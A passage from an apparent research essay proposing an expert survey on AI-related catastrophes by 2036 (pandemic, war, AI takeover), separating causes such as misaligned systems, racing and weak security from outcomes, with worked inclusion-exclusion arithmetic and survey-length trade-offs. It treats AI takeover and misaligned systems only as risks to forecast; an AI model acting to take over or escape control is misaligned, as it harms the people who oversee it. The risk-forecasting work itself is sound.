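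More elaborate models, such as *Bayesian networks*, can connect the pathways. These networks represent causes and events as points joined by arrows, and the probability of each event depends on what happened earlier. Jackson and colleagues explain that the probability tables can grow exponentially as a network becomes more complex. Standard networks also can't include feedback loops, such as a race causing a crisis that then intensifies the race.

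### A survey that separates causes from outcomes

Experts could supply some of the missing numbers if a survey asked about causes and outcomes separately. For example, it could cover three outcomes by 2036: a pandemic that kills more than a million people, a war that kills more than a million people, and an AI takeover. The pandemic and the war would count only if they would not have happened without AI.

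| Question | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is each outcome? | 3 |
| How likely is each pair of outcomes to happen together? | 3 |
| How likely is at least one of the three? | 1 |
| In 100 cases of each outcome, how many begin with a misaligned system, a deliberate human act, an error, or something else? | 12 |
| How likely would each outcome be without misaligned systems, without competition between developers, or without weak security? | 9 |

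The pandemic caused by a terrorist with a stolen model took up four rows of the Delphi study. With these questions, a respondent would count it once as a pandemic and once as starting with a deliberate act. They would name the race and the poor security that made it possible in their answer to the last question.

The first seven answers are enough to work out the probability of every combination of the three outcomes. If a respondent gave the numbers from the opening example, with 10% for each outcome, 5% for each pair and 17.5% for at least one, the chance of all three would be

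17.5% − 30% + 15% = 2.5%.

If she thought the outcomes were independent, she would give each pair 1%.

A high figure for a pair of outcomes would not establish a common cause, since a war could lead to a pandemic, so the last question applies the counterfactual test. It also allows for remedies that reduce one risk but raise another, as better alignment might raise the risk of misuse. If most respondents said that removing competition would substantially lower all three probabilities, they would be treating competition as a common cause. They could still be wrong, and they might each interpret "without competition" differently, so the survey would have to describe that case in some detail.

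Respondents would give 28 answers under this design, which would take almost an hour at two minutes each, plus time to read the definitions. A typical participant in the Delphi study had to give about 80 numbers, but many of those were quick because each set of five had to add up to 100. Joint and counterfactual probabilities are harder to think about, and some answers would contradict each other. Software could flag a pair rated more likely than one of its members, but respondents should make the correction themselves, because an automatic one would hide their confusion.

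The list of outcomes would have to be short. With 24 risks, the pairs alone would take more than nine hours at two minutes each. But a short list leaves out scenarios, and the researchers would still need the randomised test for partition dependence proposed earlier.

A long survey would also lose respondents, which could worsen the self-selection seen in the Delphi study. Jackson and colleagues add that collecting expert judgments well takes time and usually requires an experienced facilitator. A reasonable compromise would be to ask everyone the first seven questions, which would take about 15 minutes, and pay perhaps 50 randomly chosen respondents to answer the rest with an interviewer.
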